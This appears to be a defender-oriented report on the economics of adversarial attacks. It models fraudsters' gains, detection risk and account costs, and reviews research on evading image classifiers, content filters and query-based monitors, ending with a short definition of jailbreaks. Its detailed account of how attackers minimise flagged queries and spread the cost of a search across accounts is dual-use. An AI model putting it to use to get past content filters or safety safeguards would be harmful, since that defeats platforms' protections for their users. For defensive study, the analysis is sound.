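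Most of this research is about street crime, and a professional fraudster who makes thousands of attempts probably knows his risk better than a teenager who steals occasionally. Still, a defender has reason not to rely on a large loss L that attackers rarely experience.

### What a successful attack brings in

Gains are easier to measure, because victims and banks record the amounts. EBA and ECB give these averages for fraudulent transactions in 2024:

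| Type of transaction | Average value |
|---|---|
| Card payment | €76 |
| E-money payment | €105 |
| Cash withdrawal | €363 |
| Direct debit | €1,516 |
| Credit transfer | €2,155 |

The British average for remote purchase fraud, in which the criminal uses stolen card details online, by phone or by post, was £132 per case in 2025. UK Finance counts each defrauded card as one case, however many payments the fraudster made with it. The £132 is therefore closer to the total gain from a card, whereas the European card figure of €76 is closer to g for a single attempt.

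Both figures are losses to victims and banks, which may exceed what the attacker receives. The British figures include money that banks later recovered. Some fraudsters, however, avoid having to resell stolen goods. UK Finance describes criminals who advertise discounted products on fake social media profiles, wait for a customer to order, buy the item from a real shop with stolen card details and keep the customer's money. The fraudster's gain is then the discounted price the customer paid.

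Average gains also depend on the defences in place. The British average for remote purchases was £300 a decade ago, and UK Finance credits stronger authentication with lowering it. The number of cases more than doubled over the same period. The EBA and ECB suggest that some fraudsters keep card payments small to avoid detection or authentication. If a bank relaxed its checks on large payments because the average fraud is only €76, that average would probably rise.

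For an individual payment, the defender knows the amount, and this is a better upper limit on the immediate gain than any average.

### What a banned account costs

When a platform bans a fake account, the attacker's loss is at least the price of a replacement. Many platforms check a new account by sending a code to a phone number, and sellers with thousands of SIM cards will receive the code for a fee. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports average prices from July 2024 to July 2025:

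| Country of the phone number | Average price |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

Prices also varied by platform, from a worldwide average of $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp.

At these prices, a ban does very little to deter an attacker who keeps what he has already gained. Suppose each spam message earns him one cent after costs, and a ban costs him only a new US verification. He breaks even if the probability of a ban per message is 0.01/0.26, or about 0.04, so the account has to last about 26 messages on average. At the Japanese price, it would have to last 493. If each attack nets more than 26 cents, the US ban would not be a sufficient deterrent even if every attack were detected.

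A working account can cost more than the listed price because some verification attempts fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. If both charged the US average and gave no refunds, a successful verification would cost $1.24 from the first and $0.29 from the second. Some platforms also ban the internet address used in a failed registration, which can add to the loss.

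The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* explains that the index behind these figures weights prices by the number of verifications each seller has in stock. It therefore reflects the prices sellers offer, not what buyers pay. Prices also change with demand, rising by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp in the 30 days before national elections.

A defender should look for the cheapest account that would work for the attack, even if it is registered in another country. University of Cambridge researchers point out that a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about US politics without most readers noticing, so the price of US accounts doesn't protect US users. Local accounts are more useful on WhatsApp and Telegram, where the account's phone number is visible.

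The cost also depends on what the attacker needs. Kireev and colleagues put the price of a SIM card at $10 in their experiment on loan applications, where the applicant must provide a phone number. A spammer who needs to receive only one code can pay a small fraction of that. An established account with a real customer history may be worth far more than either, and a platform can add to the loss by freezing the account's balance. An attacker loses less from a single detection if the platform bans accounts only after several strikes.

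### Prosecution

Prosecution could make L very large, but it is rare compared with the number of frauds. UK Finance reports that a specialist police unit funded by the banking industry made 2,445 arrests and secured 1,110 convictions between 2004 and 2025. That is about 50 convictions a year, compared with 4.06 million cases of payment fraud in 2025.

If each conviction costs the offender the equivalent of £100,000, the expected penalty is about £1.24 per case, averaged over all the cases in a year. This average is total penalties divided by total cases, so it doesn't depend on how many cards each convicted person had used. The true figure is higher because other police forces also secure convictions, but there would have to be about a hundred times as many convictions for the average penalty to approach the £132 gain from a card.

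The average is a poor estimate of any particular attacker's risk. Someone who uses his own name in Britain may face a serious risk of conviction, while someone abroad may face almost none.

It is often clearer to keep such different penalties apart. If there is a 90% chance that the fraudster loses a $20 card and a one-in-10,000 chance that he receives a punishment worth $100,000 to him, the expected loss is

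0.90 × 20 + 0.0001 × 100,000 = 18 + 10 = $28

Using p = 0.90 with L = $100,000 would be an obvious mistake, but a milder version is easy to make when the detection rate and the penalty come from different sources.

### Burnt methods and the effect of AI

Detection can also cost the attacker a method that took time and money to develop. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give a simple formula for the value of an attack on a software flaw:

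value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − development cost

This explains why criminals have tended to attack popular software. An attack costs about as much to develop for software with a thousand users as for software with a million, so criminals need many victims to recover the cost.

The formula also suggests a way to estimate the attacker's loss when detection makes a method unusable. He can develop a replacement or give up, so he loses at most the cost of a replacement plus the profits he misses while developing it. He loses less if the old method would soon have stopped working anyway.

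Large language models can lower the development cost. Carlini and colleagues had a model examine 200 little-used browser extensions for security flaws. The search cost $270 and found three serious flaws that the researchers could confirm, or $90 per flaw, excluding the researchers' time. They judged this not yet profitable for an attacker. But their experiments used models from early 2025, and they noted that one later model was better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords and cost less than a hundredth as much. Since much more capable models are now available, a defender should not treat those costs as a lower bound.

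A lower development cost makes more attacks worth developing and reduces the attacker's loss when a method is detected. Suppose the whole $1,000 loss in the running example is the cost of replacing a method, and AI reduces it to $100. If a detected attacker also forfeits the gain, the break-even probability of detection rises from 0.15 to 0.60, so the bank would have to detect four times as many attempts to deter the same attacker.

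AI can also increase the gain. In a test on half a million company emails, language models found over 600 passwords, while a traditional tool found slightly more than 300. The models cost roughly $60 to $100 to run, and the tool cost $1.50. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the extra spending would pay for itself if each password were worth more than 40 cents, assuming that removing false results costs nothing.

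Carlini and colleagues argue that unreliable models are not much of an obstacle, because an attack that fails 10% of the time loses only 10% of its value. This holds when a failure has no further consequences. If each failure also led to detection in the running example, a 10% failure rate would cost the attacker $20 in lost gains and another $100 in penalties. They recognise a similar danger in phishing messages sent from a victim's account, where one suspicious recipient can alert the victim and end the attack. They expect AI to help here too, by tailoring each message to its recipient, which would lower p.

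### Using poor estimates safely

A defender who can't estimate these values well can still choose them so that they overestimate the attacker's expected utility. Expected utility rises with g and falls with c, p and L, so the safe choice is the highest value in the range for g and the lowest in the ranges for the other three. If the attack loses money at those values, it loses money for every combination within the ranges.

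Suppose that detection forfeits the gain, and that the defender believes g is between $100 and $200, c between $5 and $20, p between 0.02 and 0.10, and L between $20 and $1,000. If the defender cautiously assumes the values most favorable to the attacker, the attack is worth about $191. With the least favorable values, the attacker expects to lose $30. The defender cannot claim to have deterred this attacker, even though the attack loses money under some plausible estimates.

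The low value for p has to be no higher than the true chance of detection or the attacker's own estimate of it, whichever is lower. An overconfident fraudster attacks even when the real odds are against him, and the bank still has to deal with the fraud.

Underestimating an attacker's budget can leave attacks profitable. When Kireev and colleagues trained a model to resist attackers with a budget of $10, an attacker with $1,000 to spend still made a high profit. But training against a larger budget can reduce accuracy. In their card-fraud experiment, training against a budget of $30 reduced it so much that it was better to ignore the features the attacker could change.

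The safe values also show only whether an attack could be worthwhile, and don't reliably predict which version the attacker will choose. With p and L near zero, he appears to have no reason to put effort or money into an elaborate disguise, so the model predicts the version that passes with the fewest resources. A real attacker who fears detection may spend more. The defender should therefore test every version within the attacker's means, not only the one the model predicts.

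It is more useful to estimate some terms accurately than others. Starting from the running example, moving p across the range above changes the expected utility by $96, compared with $95 for g, $49 for L and $15 for c. But if L is about $20, moving p across its whole range changes the expected utility by less than $18. It therefore makes sense to find out roughly what attackers stand to lose before spending much on measuring how often they are caught.

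The defender can measure p by reviewing a random sample of the payments that passed. If a bank recognises 800 frauds per million payments by other means, and the sample suggests that it misses another 200, p is about 0.80. The attacker has no comparable way to count unnoticed frauds.

The sample has to be large because the 3/n rule also applies to the defender. If investigators review 1,000 payments and find no fraud, up to 0.3% of payments could still be fraudulent, even if the investigators never miss a case. That is more than four times the recorded European rate for remote card payments. To lower the bound to that rate, they would have to review about 4,400 payments without finding any fraud.

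## How this attacker differs from one limited by distance

Most research on evasion attacks needs no estimates of p or L. Its attacker has no gain, cost or fear of being caught, only a limit on how far he can move the input. He looks for the x' that solves

maximise ℓ(f(x'), y) subject to ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label, and the loss ℓ measures how far the classifier's score is from that label. This loss is unrelated to the attacker's loss L. The expression ‖x' − x‖ is the distance between the altered and the original input. For images, researchers often use the largest change to any one colour value. These values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8.

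*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a common way to solve this problem. The attacker repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and brings it back within ε if it has gone too far. He finds the direction from the model's gradient, which he can compute exactly only with full access to the model.

Kireev and colleagues explain that researchers limit the distance so that the change goes unnoticed and the input keeps its meaning, as when an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. The distance-based model uses a single limit, ε, to represent both concerns, while an expected-utility model treats them separately. Whether somebody notices the change affects p, while a loss of meaning mostly affects g, because a spam message that no longer advertises anything earns the attacker nothing.

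### Distance as a special case of expected utility

The attacker in the distance-based model behaves like an expected-utility attacker with rather unusual values. (This derivation and the ones that follow from it are original, and nobody has tested them on real attackers.) Suppose that changes are free and that detection depends only on the distance d between x' and x:

p(d) = 0 if d ≤ ε, and p(d) = 1 if d > ε

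Within ε, an x' that fools the classifier is worth the full gain g, and one that fails is worth nothing. Beyond ε, detection is certain, so x' is worth −L if detection forfeits the gain and g − L if the attacker keeps it. If L is larger than g, he loses money either way, so he is willing to make any change up to ε but no larger one, which is the standard constraint. Maximising ℓ is then a practical way to find an x' that fools the classifier.

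The defender no longer has to estimate g or L, because an attacker who stands to gain a cent behaves just like one who stands to gain a million dollars, provided L is larger still. But the defender has to assume that nobody ever notices a change of size ε and that somebody always notices a slightly larger one.

Now let the risk rise smoothly with distance:

p(d) = 1 − e^(−λd)

Each extra unit of distance then works like another independent check. If changes are still free and detection forfeits the gain, the earlier formula for such checks gives, for an x' that fools the classifier,

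EU = (g + L)e^(−λd) − L

This is zero when e^(λd) = 1 + g/L, so the largest distance worth risking is

d* = ln(1 + g/L)/λ

Suppose two people each try to get a fraudulent $200 payment past the bank. One uses an account in his own name and would lose $2,000 if the bank detected the fraud. The other would lose only a $20 stolen card. With λ = 0.1, their limits are:

| Attacker | g/L | Largest distance worth risking | p at that distance |
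|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Card thief | 10 | 24 | 0.91 |

The card thief will go about 25 times as far as the account holder, whatever λ is, so no single ε describes both. A defender who chose ε = 5 would worry about changes that the account holder would never risk, and would ignore most of the range open to the thief. If the thief keeps the $200 when detected, he won't give up at any distance.

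These distances are upper limits. Since the risk rises with distance, both attackers prefer the smallest change that fools the classifier, so they behave differently only when small changes fail. If the classifier withstands every change of up to one unit, the account holder gives up, while the card thief tries larger changes.

The shape of the curve also affects the gap between the two limits. With p(d) = 1 − e^(−(λd)²), the risk stays low for longer and then rises more steeply, and the thief's limit is only about five times the account holder's. As the power of λd increases above 2, the curve approaches a sudden jump and the two limits converge. A single ε is therefore a good approximation if people almost never notice changes below a certain size and almost always notice larger ones.

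### Do people notice?

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested whether 330 people could tell when a picture had been altered. Each person saw 50 pictures of birds, some unaltered and some with changes of 1/255 to 8/255. They almost always missed the smallest changes, but they spotted a majority of the changes at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255, the budget that researchers most often use. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that changes of this size may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks.

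The detection risk in this experiment rose gradually. An exponential curve that passes through 80% at 8/255 gives 55% at 4/255, which fits the results, and 18% at 1/255, which looks too high. The true curve probably starts flatter than the exponential, but it has no sharp jump at which to set a single limit ε.

The same ε can also carry very different risks of detection. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which studies attacks on models that process images and text, people identified only 27.4% of altered images at a budget of 8 and 42% at 16. The images, the attack method and the pattern of changes all differed from those of Redgrave and Czajka.

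A second experiment in the same paper compared four attack methods, all with a budget of 16. Participants picked out 84% of the images from the most obvious method and about 30% of those from each of the two least obvious. The researchers had told them that exactly half of the images were altered, although all of them were, and asked them to choose half. The average therefore had to be about 50%, so the percentages only rank the methods and do not estimate p. Still, methods with the same budget should have come out about equal if distance determined how noticeable a change is.

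Participants in all these experiments knew they were looking for altered images. A content moderator who has a few seconds per image and no warning would probably notice fewer of them.

If pixel distance is a poor guide, an attacker might do better to ignore it and make changes that look natural, such as giving a wall a different colour. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke et al., 2025) tested six attacks of this kind on 346 people, who rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Unaltered images averaged between 0.6 and 1.0, depending on the experiment, and altered ones between −0.5 and −1.7. None of the attacks came close to the 0.2-point difference that the study would have counted as imperceptible.

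They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rate the images that had fooled the classifier. The table shows three of the attacks. Its last column, calculated for this report, shows how many of all the attempted images would fool the classifier and avoid a negative rating from GPT-4o.

| Attack | Fools the classifier | Average human rating | GPT-4o rates as modified | Gets past both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
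| NCF (recolours the image) | 92% | −1.69 | 95% | 5% |
| ACA (generates a new version) | 43% | −1.16 | 61% | 17% |
| AdvPP (sharpens edges, distorts the background) | 8% | −0.52 | 29% | 6% |

By the usual measure, NCF is by far the strongest attack. But if the defender also has GPT-4o check the images, ACA succeeds more than three times as often as NCF, and even AdvPP succeeds slightly more often than NCF. An attacker who loses something when detected has a further reason to avoid NCF. Even if he sends only images he already knows fool the classifier, p is about 0.95 for NCF and 0.29 for AdvPP.

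A better measure of distance might solve the problem, but none seems to exist yet. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 automated measures of image similarity with the human ratings. Even the best measure's correlation with the ratings was rarely above 0.3, and it was close to zero for three of the six attacks.

Distance is also an imperfect guide to whether an image keeps its meaning. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a picture of a house that, after changes within 8/255, a model classified as a road. Most people who chose from a short list of classes also saw a road. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), people failed to classify many of the altered images that had fooled a very robust model. It seems wrong to count these as classifier mistakes if people make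 them too.

### Payments have no visible distance

It is hard to say which changes to tabular data are unnoticeable. Kireev and colleagues ask whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. Normally nobody sees both versions of the payment, so there is no obvious way to answer.

The distance also depends on how the bank stores the data. Suppose it divides amounts by $10,000 and gives each type of device its own column, with a 1 for the device in use and a 0 for the others. Raising the payment from $200 to $2,000 then changes one column by 0.18, while switching devices changes two columns by 1 each. Measured by the largest change in any one column, the switch is more than five times as big, even though it costs the attacker only ten cents. The bank could make the switch smaller by choosing a different scale, but this would have no effect on fraudsters.

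Kireev and colleagues also see no reason to ignore an attacker who raises the payment to $2,000. The change is large, but it also increases the gain from the fraud. If the disguise still costs $20 and a detected attacker still loses the gain plus $1,000, the break-even detection probability rises from 0.15 to 1,980/3,000 = 0.66. The larger payment can therefore be worth making even if it is much more likely to be detected.

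For similar reasons, they don't require the altered input to keep its original meaning. If an attacker can afford an input that gets him what he wants, that input is a threat no matter how little it resembles the original.

### When attackers need small changes

Even for images, attackers may have little reason to keep changes small. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted attacks by what the attacker is free to submit and looked for a realistic example of each. The last column of the table below restates their categories in terms of expected utility.

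| What the attacker can submit | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A given input with changes that no person can detect | No compelling example | p |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | Pirated stream of a boxing match | g |
| Any input that looks real | Disguise at an entrance with guards | p |
| Any input with the required content or function | Spam, malware | g |
| Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone | Neither |

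People who watch a pirated boxing match know it is pirated and will put up with cropping or a large border as long as they can follow the fight, so the pirate has to fool only the automated copyright check. A spammer can write a new message from scratch, in which case there is no original x from which to measure a distance.

Gilmer and colleagues also examined the examples that other researchers had used to justify small changes. One was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. An attacker who wants to cause a crash could knock the sign over, which takes less skill and works in any light. Another was a number plate altered so that traffic cameras would misread it. The driver might want the plate to look normal in case the police stop him, but if the misreading led to another motorist being fined, that motorist could challenge the ticket and have a person look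 at the photograph. A spray that overexposes the plate in photographs would work better for the driver.

They accept that a less noticeable attack can help an attacker because it may be easier to deny or work for longer before anyone detects it. But an attacker who can't find an undetectable change may still use a detectable one. This fits an attacker who prefers a low p but will accept a higher one if the gain justifies it.

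An attacker may not need to modify an input at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, he submits ordinary inputs and hopes the classifier gets one wrong. The perturbation distance is zero, so no distance budget excludes the attack, and it works against any classifier that makes mistakes on normal data.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, studied phishing pages that attackers had actually used, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. They started with 9,174 pages that a commercial detector could not confidently classify in July 2022, and went through about half of them until they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples. Most of the tricks were simple. The attackers had altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo or other parts of the image on 20, and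 left out the company's name on 16.

A visitor could see many of these changes, but he doesn't have the real page next to the fake one, and he may type in his password anyway. The phisher cares how many visitors become suspicious, because that number affects both his gain and the chance that someone reports the page.

The sample includes only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would miss any page that fooled the detector completely. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't prove how any particular page was made. And the pages date from 2022, before AI made sophisticated attacks as cheap to develop as they are now. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detection, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim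 and adds no new data.

Whether attackers use gradients is also separate from whether they limit themselves to small changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best ones. This would be a less efficient search for the same kind of input.

The better evidence against the distance-based model is that it leaves out much of a real system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's defences against spam, in which the classifier that examines a post's content is the last of four layers. The others check for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour. A spammer could alter a picture too slightly for anyone to see and still lose his account for posting it 500 times in an hour. His risk of detection depends on his behaviour as well as the picture, but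 the distance between x' and x measures only the change to the picture.

Apruzzese and colleagues count getting caught among the costs a defence can impose, and want researchers to include costs in their models of both attackers and defenders. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences they reviewed from leading security conferences, 27% did not mention costs. In a 2023 talk, they added that only three gave a cost in dollars.

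### The case for distance

Despite these problems, distance is useful because it lets a defender test a classifier without knowing what attackers want or fear. If the classifier gives the same answer for every x' within ε of x, that result holds even if the defender has badly misjudged attackers' motives. Those motives still matter when choosing ε, though, and Kireev and colleagues point out that this choice takes knowledge of the domain, just as estimating costs does.

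A distance limit also lets two research teams that use the same images and the same ε compare their classifiers directly, which is much harder if each team has made its own guesses about g and L. Small distances also make labelling easier, because an image very close to a labelled picture of a cat can usually take the same label. Researchers can then test a model on any number of new images without asking people what they show.

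Gilmer and colleagues agree that clear rules helped the field grow. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, had earlier proposed the distance problem with two other researchers as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would also work against other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues write that, by 2018, the best solutions did not seem to work against those attacks. Goodfellow adds in a separate note that research on small changes can still be useful basic science and may later benefit security.

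In some cases people do compare the altered input with the original. For example, someone might add noise to his own photographs to stop an image generator from learning his face, and want them to look the same as before. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tests such a method. Twenty-six volunteers saw original and altered faces side by side, and could not tell which was which at ε = 4/255. A small ε suits this user's goal, but the right value depends on the type of noise, since Redgrave and Czajka's participants spotted most changes of that size without seeing the original.

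Perhaps the strongest argument for limiting the attacker by distance is that it makes proofs possible. Suppose a classifier's score can change by at most K for each unit of distance. If a payment scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the attacker must lower the score by at least 0.4, so no change smaller than 0.4/K can succeed. Nobody can prove a similar statement about p, because it depends on what investigators and cardholders do.

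A defender can combine such a proof with an estimate of risk. If the classifier withstands every change up to ε, the attacker has to go further, and his risk of detection is more than 1 − e^(−λε). Rearranging the formula for d* shows that this is enough to deter him if

g/L ≤ e^(λε) − 1

With λ = 0.1 and ε = 5, the right-hand side is about 0.65. The account holder, whose ratio is 0.1, would not attack, but the card thief, whose ratio is 10, would. To deter the thief as well, the classifier would have to withstand changes of up to 24 units.

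## Pricing attacks that need many queries

An attacker rarely knows in advance how large a change will fool the classifier. If he has his own copy of the model, he can find out on his own computer, and the defender sees only the finished x'. Without a copy, he has to send trial inputs to the real system and observe how it responds. The defender can detect any of these trials, so the attacker risks detection before he gains anything.

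Eykholt and colleagues counted the queries needed to fool a model that classifies small images. An attacker who could see the model's scores but not its inner workings needed 63 queries per image on average. Training the model on attacked inputs (adversarial training) raised the average only to 72, a difference within the margin of error.

An attacker who sees only the final decision has less information to work with. The first attack of this kind, published in 2017, needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later attacks need a tenth to a thousandth as many, and researchers have usually ranked them by the number of queries.

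### Two prices for a query

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the total is the wrong number to count when the classifier protects something. A platform has no reason to react when a user uploads a selfie, but it may suspend a user whose uploads keep failing its content filter. They therefore give queries two prices:

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

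The attacker sends Q_total queries, each at a small cost c₀. The classifier labels Q_flagged of these as bad, and each flagged query has an extra cost c_flagged. Only the classifier's label determines whether a query is flagged, so a picture of a puppy that the filter mistakes for pornography counts, but a successful adversarial example does not.

In this model, a flagged query that counts towards a suspension is a detection with a small loss. If an account costs A and the platform closes it after k flagged queries, the loss per flagged query is c_flagged = A/k.

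Debenedetti and colleagues ran existing attacks against a model trained on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, and counted a query as flagged whenever the model still gave the original label. The table shows the median number of queries needed to reduce the change to the image to a fixed size. The first four attacks limit the overall change, and the last two limit the largest change to any one colour value.

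| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| Boundary | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| RayS | 328 | 244 | 74% |
| HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |

At least half of the queries were flagged in every case. The share of queries flagged is a poor guide to cost, though, because RayS has the second-highest share but by far the fewest flagged queries.

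An attacker can avoid making flagged queries during the search by preparing x' on a stand-in model and sending only the finished version to the real system, but Debenedetti and colleagues note that such attacks succeed less often. If he wants to train the stand-in on the real system's answers, he has to send that system bad inputs as well as good ones, so he makes flagged queries again.

### Counting accounts

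Debenedetti and colleagues also modified the attacks to make fewer flagged queries, though this required more unflagged ones. They tested RayS and its modified version with 200 pictures on a commercial filter for sexual images. The changes were noticeable, but the pictures still showed the same content.

| | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts, at seven violations each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
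| Modified RayS | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The last column takes the flagged queries needed to evade the filter with a single picture and divides them by seven, the number of violations after which Facebook stopped a user from posting for a day. This is a calculation, since the commercial filter charged the same for every query and the researchers lost no accounts. If a new account costs only the 26 cents of an American phone verification, 12 accounts cost $3.12 and 25 cost $6.50.

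The modified attack makes 93 fewer flagged queries but 86 more queries in total, so it is cheaper whenever the ratio R = c_flagged/c₀ is above 86/93, or about 0.92. A defender who expects flagged queries to carry any real penalty can assume that attackers would prefer the modified attack.

The benefit of modifying the attack is much less clear for HopSkipJump. By Debenedetti and colleagues' figures, their modified version of the attack on overall change reduces flagged queries from 953 to about 610, but raises ordinary queries from about 800 to 1.1 million. The modified version is cheaper only if R, the cost of a flagged query relative to an ordinary one, is above roughly 3,300.

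Debenedetti and colleagues put R between 1,000 and 10,000, which they call an educated guess. They based it on what one account could do in a few days under the platform rules of 2023. Facebook let users upload 1,000 photos to an album. Twitter, now X, allowed 2,400 posts a day but suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers took to mean five to ten. An account could therefore make at least a thousand times as many ordinary queries as flagged ones. Their estimate assumes that opening accounts is the attacker's main expense.

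### The rules since 2023

Meta's *Restricting accounts*, last updated in November 2024, still lists a one-day restriction on posting after seven strikes and a 30-day restriction after ten. An account can be used again after a one-day restriction, so the figures of 12 and 25 accounts apply to an attacker who doesn't wait for the restriction to end.

Meta's *Disabling accounts*, updated in July 2025, is stricter. Meta may remove an account after five strikes, or after one if the violation is severe enough. At five strikes per account, the modified attack on the content filter would use up 16 accounts and the other attack 35. At one strike per account, they would use up 79 and 172. The modified attack needs a little under half as many accounts under each of these rules.

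Meta also tries to disable accounts that people open to get around its restrictions. This is a problem for the whole calculation, which treats accounts as separate purchases. If Meta can tell that 12 accounts belong to one person, it may close them all at the first serious violation.

X made a larger change. It now limits unverified accounts to 50 original posts and 200 replies a day, although the old limit of 2,400 still appears lower on the same help page. PhilSTAR Life's *Free accounts on X are now limited to 50 posts a day* (2026) dates the change to May 2026.

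Suppose an attack lasts three days and X suspends an account after seven violations (X does not publish the real number). Under the old limit, an account could make 7,200 ordinary queries for every seven flagged ones, so R was about 1,000. Under the current limit, R is about 21, or 107 if replies work as well as posts. At those values, the modified HopSkipJump attack is far more expensive than the original, but the modified RayS attack is still cheaper than the original RayS.

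### When ordinary queries cost more

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli's *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) had already objected that Debenedetti and colleagues gave too little weight to ordinary queries. In their example, an attack on X makes a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, the 100 flagged queries use up ten accounts, while the million ordinary queries use up about 400 at 2,400 posts per account.

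A ratio of a million ordinary queries to 100 flagged ones looks too high. The figures for the modified HopSkipJump attack imply 1.1 million ordinary queries, which would use up roughly 470 accounts, and about 610 flagged ones, which would use up roughly 61. The objection still holds, because the supposedly cheap ordinary queries use up more than seven times as many accounts as the flagged ones.

The example also assumes that the attacker opens a new account each time he reaches the daily limit, but he could wait until the next day instead. With ten accounts, a million posts would have taken him 42 days under the old limit. At 50 posts a day per account, they would take the same ten accounts about five and a half years, and he would need 20,000 accounts to finish in a day.

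Salmani and colleagues designed attacks that adjust to any ratio between the cost of a flagged query and the cost of an ordinary one. The benefit depends heavily on this ratio. At a ratio of 2, their version of HopSkipJump reduced the median change to an image from 2.24 to 2.13 for the same total cost. At a ratio of 1,000, it reduced the median from 23.72 to 12.28.

Raising the penalty for flagged queries has limited benefit for a defender, because the attacker can shift towards ordinary queries. For one part of the attack, Salmani and colleagues prove that the expected cost grows no faster than c*/ln(c* + 1), where c* is the cost of a flagged query relative to an ordinary one. Raising c* from 100 to 1,000 multiplies this bound by about 6.7 rather than ten. Limiting ordinary queries makes the shift more expensive, but it also restricts genuine users who post a lot.

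### A few hundred warnings

The formula adds the same amount for the first flagged query as for the hundredth. Eykholt and colleagues doubt that a defender would treat every flagged query the same. They consider the few hundred flagged queries that the modified attacks can still make plenty to alert a defender, who could then tighten the limits or have someone investigate.

Suppose each flagged query has a small, independent chance of triggering an investigation that ends the attack. If that chance is 1%, an attacker who makes 79 flagged queries completes the search 45% of the time, and one who makes 172 completes it 18% of the time. At 5%, the first attacker succeeds less than 2% of the time and the second almost never. Under the cost formula, the first attack would still cost about half as much as the second, although neither is likely to work.

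Besides counting flagged queries, a platform could detect an attack by comparing successive queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reviews several monitors that do this, but Debenedetti and colleagues leave such monitors out of their analysis. They assume only that a platform bans users who are flagged too often, which they expect any security system to do.

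Sending many queries can also attract attention. *From Head to Tail*, a 2025 paper on reconstructing faces from a recognition model, estimates that 100,000 queries to a paid service cost about $100, or a tenth of a cent each. It adds that a provider could easily notice so many similar requests and block them. At that price, the provider may stop the attacker well before he runs out of money.

### Spreading the cost of a search

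A search that costs far more than one attack brings in can still pay if the attacker can use the result again. Let S be the cost of the search and u the expected utility of each later use. He breaks even after

n* = S/u

uses. In the running example, u is $120 at p = 0.05. Suppose the fraudster has to find a disguise by trial and error, and the bank blocks a $20 card each time it refuses a payment. Suppose too that the search takes as many refusals as the attacks on the content filter took flagged queries, and that the disguise then works on every card. (The counts come from images, so they only illustrate the arithmetic.) With 79 refusals, S is $1,580 and he needs 14 uses. With 172, S is $3,440 and he needs 29.

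He may not get that many. If the first detection also makes the disguise useless, he can expect 1/p = 20 uses. The search is worthwhile only if it costs less than the value of the campaign that follows:

S < [(1 − p)g − c − pL]/p

Solving for p gives a new break-even probability:

p* = (g − c)/(g + L + S)

The search cost S appears in the same place in the formula as L, the loss on detection, because a fraudster whose method is detected has to pay for another search before he can continue. A modeller who includes S should therefore leave the cost of replacing the method out of L.

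| Refusals during the search | S | Uses to break even | Expected profit at p = 0.05 | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0 | $2,400 | 0.150 |
| 79 | $1,580 | 14 | $820 | 0.065 |
| 172 | $3,440 | 29 | −$1,040 | 0.039 |

If the attacker's search incurs 172 refusals, detecting one fraud in 20 is enough for the bank to deter this attacker. Without the search, the bank would have to detect three times as many frauds.

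A small chance of discovery during the search also reduces the fraudster's expected profit. If each of the 79 refusals has a 1% chance of revealing his method to the bank, he has a 45% chance of completing the search and running a campaign worth $2,400. On average, he sends about 55 payments before he finishes or the bank stops him, which costs him $1,096 in cards. His expected profit of $820 becomes an expected loss of about $11.

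An attacker can spread the cost of a search over several attacks only if the result works more than once. Once a picture has passed a filter, the attacker can upload it many times, at least until someone reports it. A disguise that worked for a payment on one card may fail on the next, so the attacker may have to repeat part of the search.

### What a jailbreak costs

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its safeguards should refuse. Some jailbreaks work for a single request, but others work for most requests of a certain kind, which lets an attacker spread the cost of finding one over many requests.

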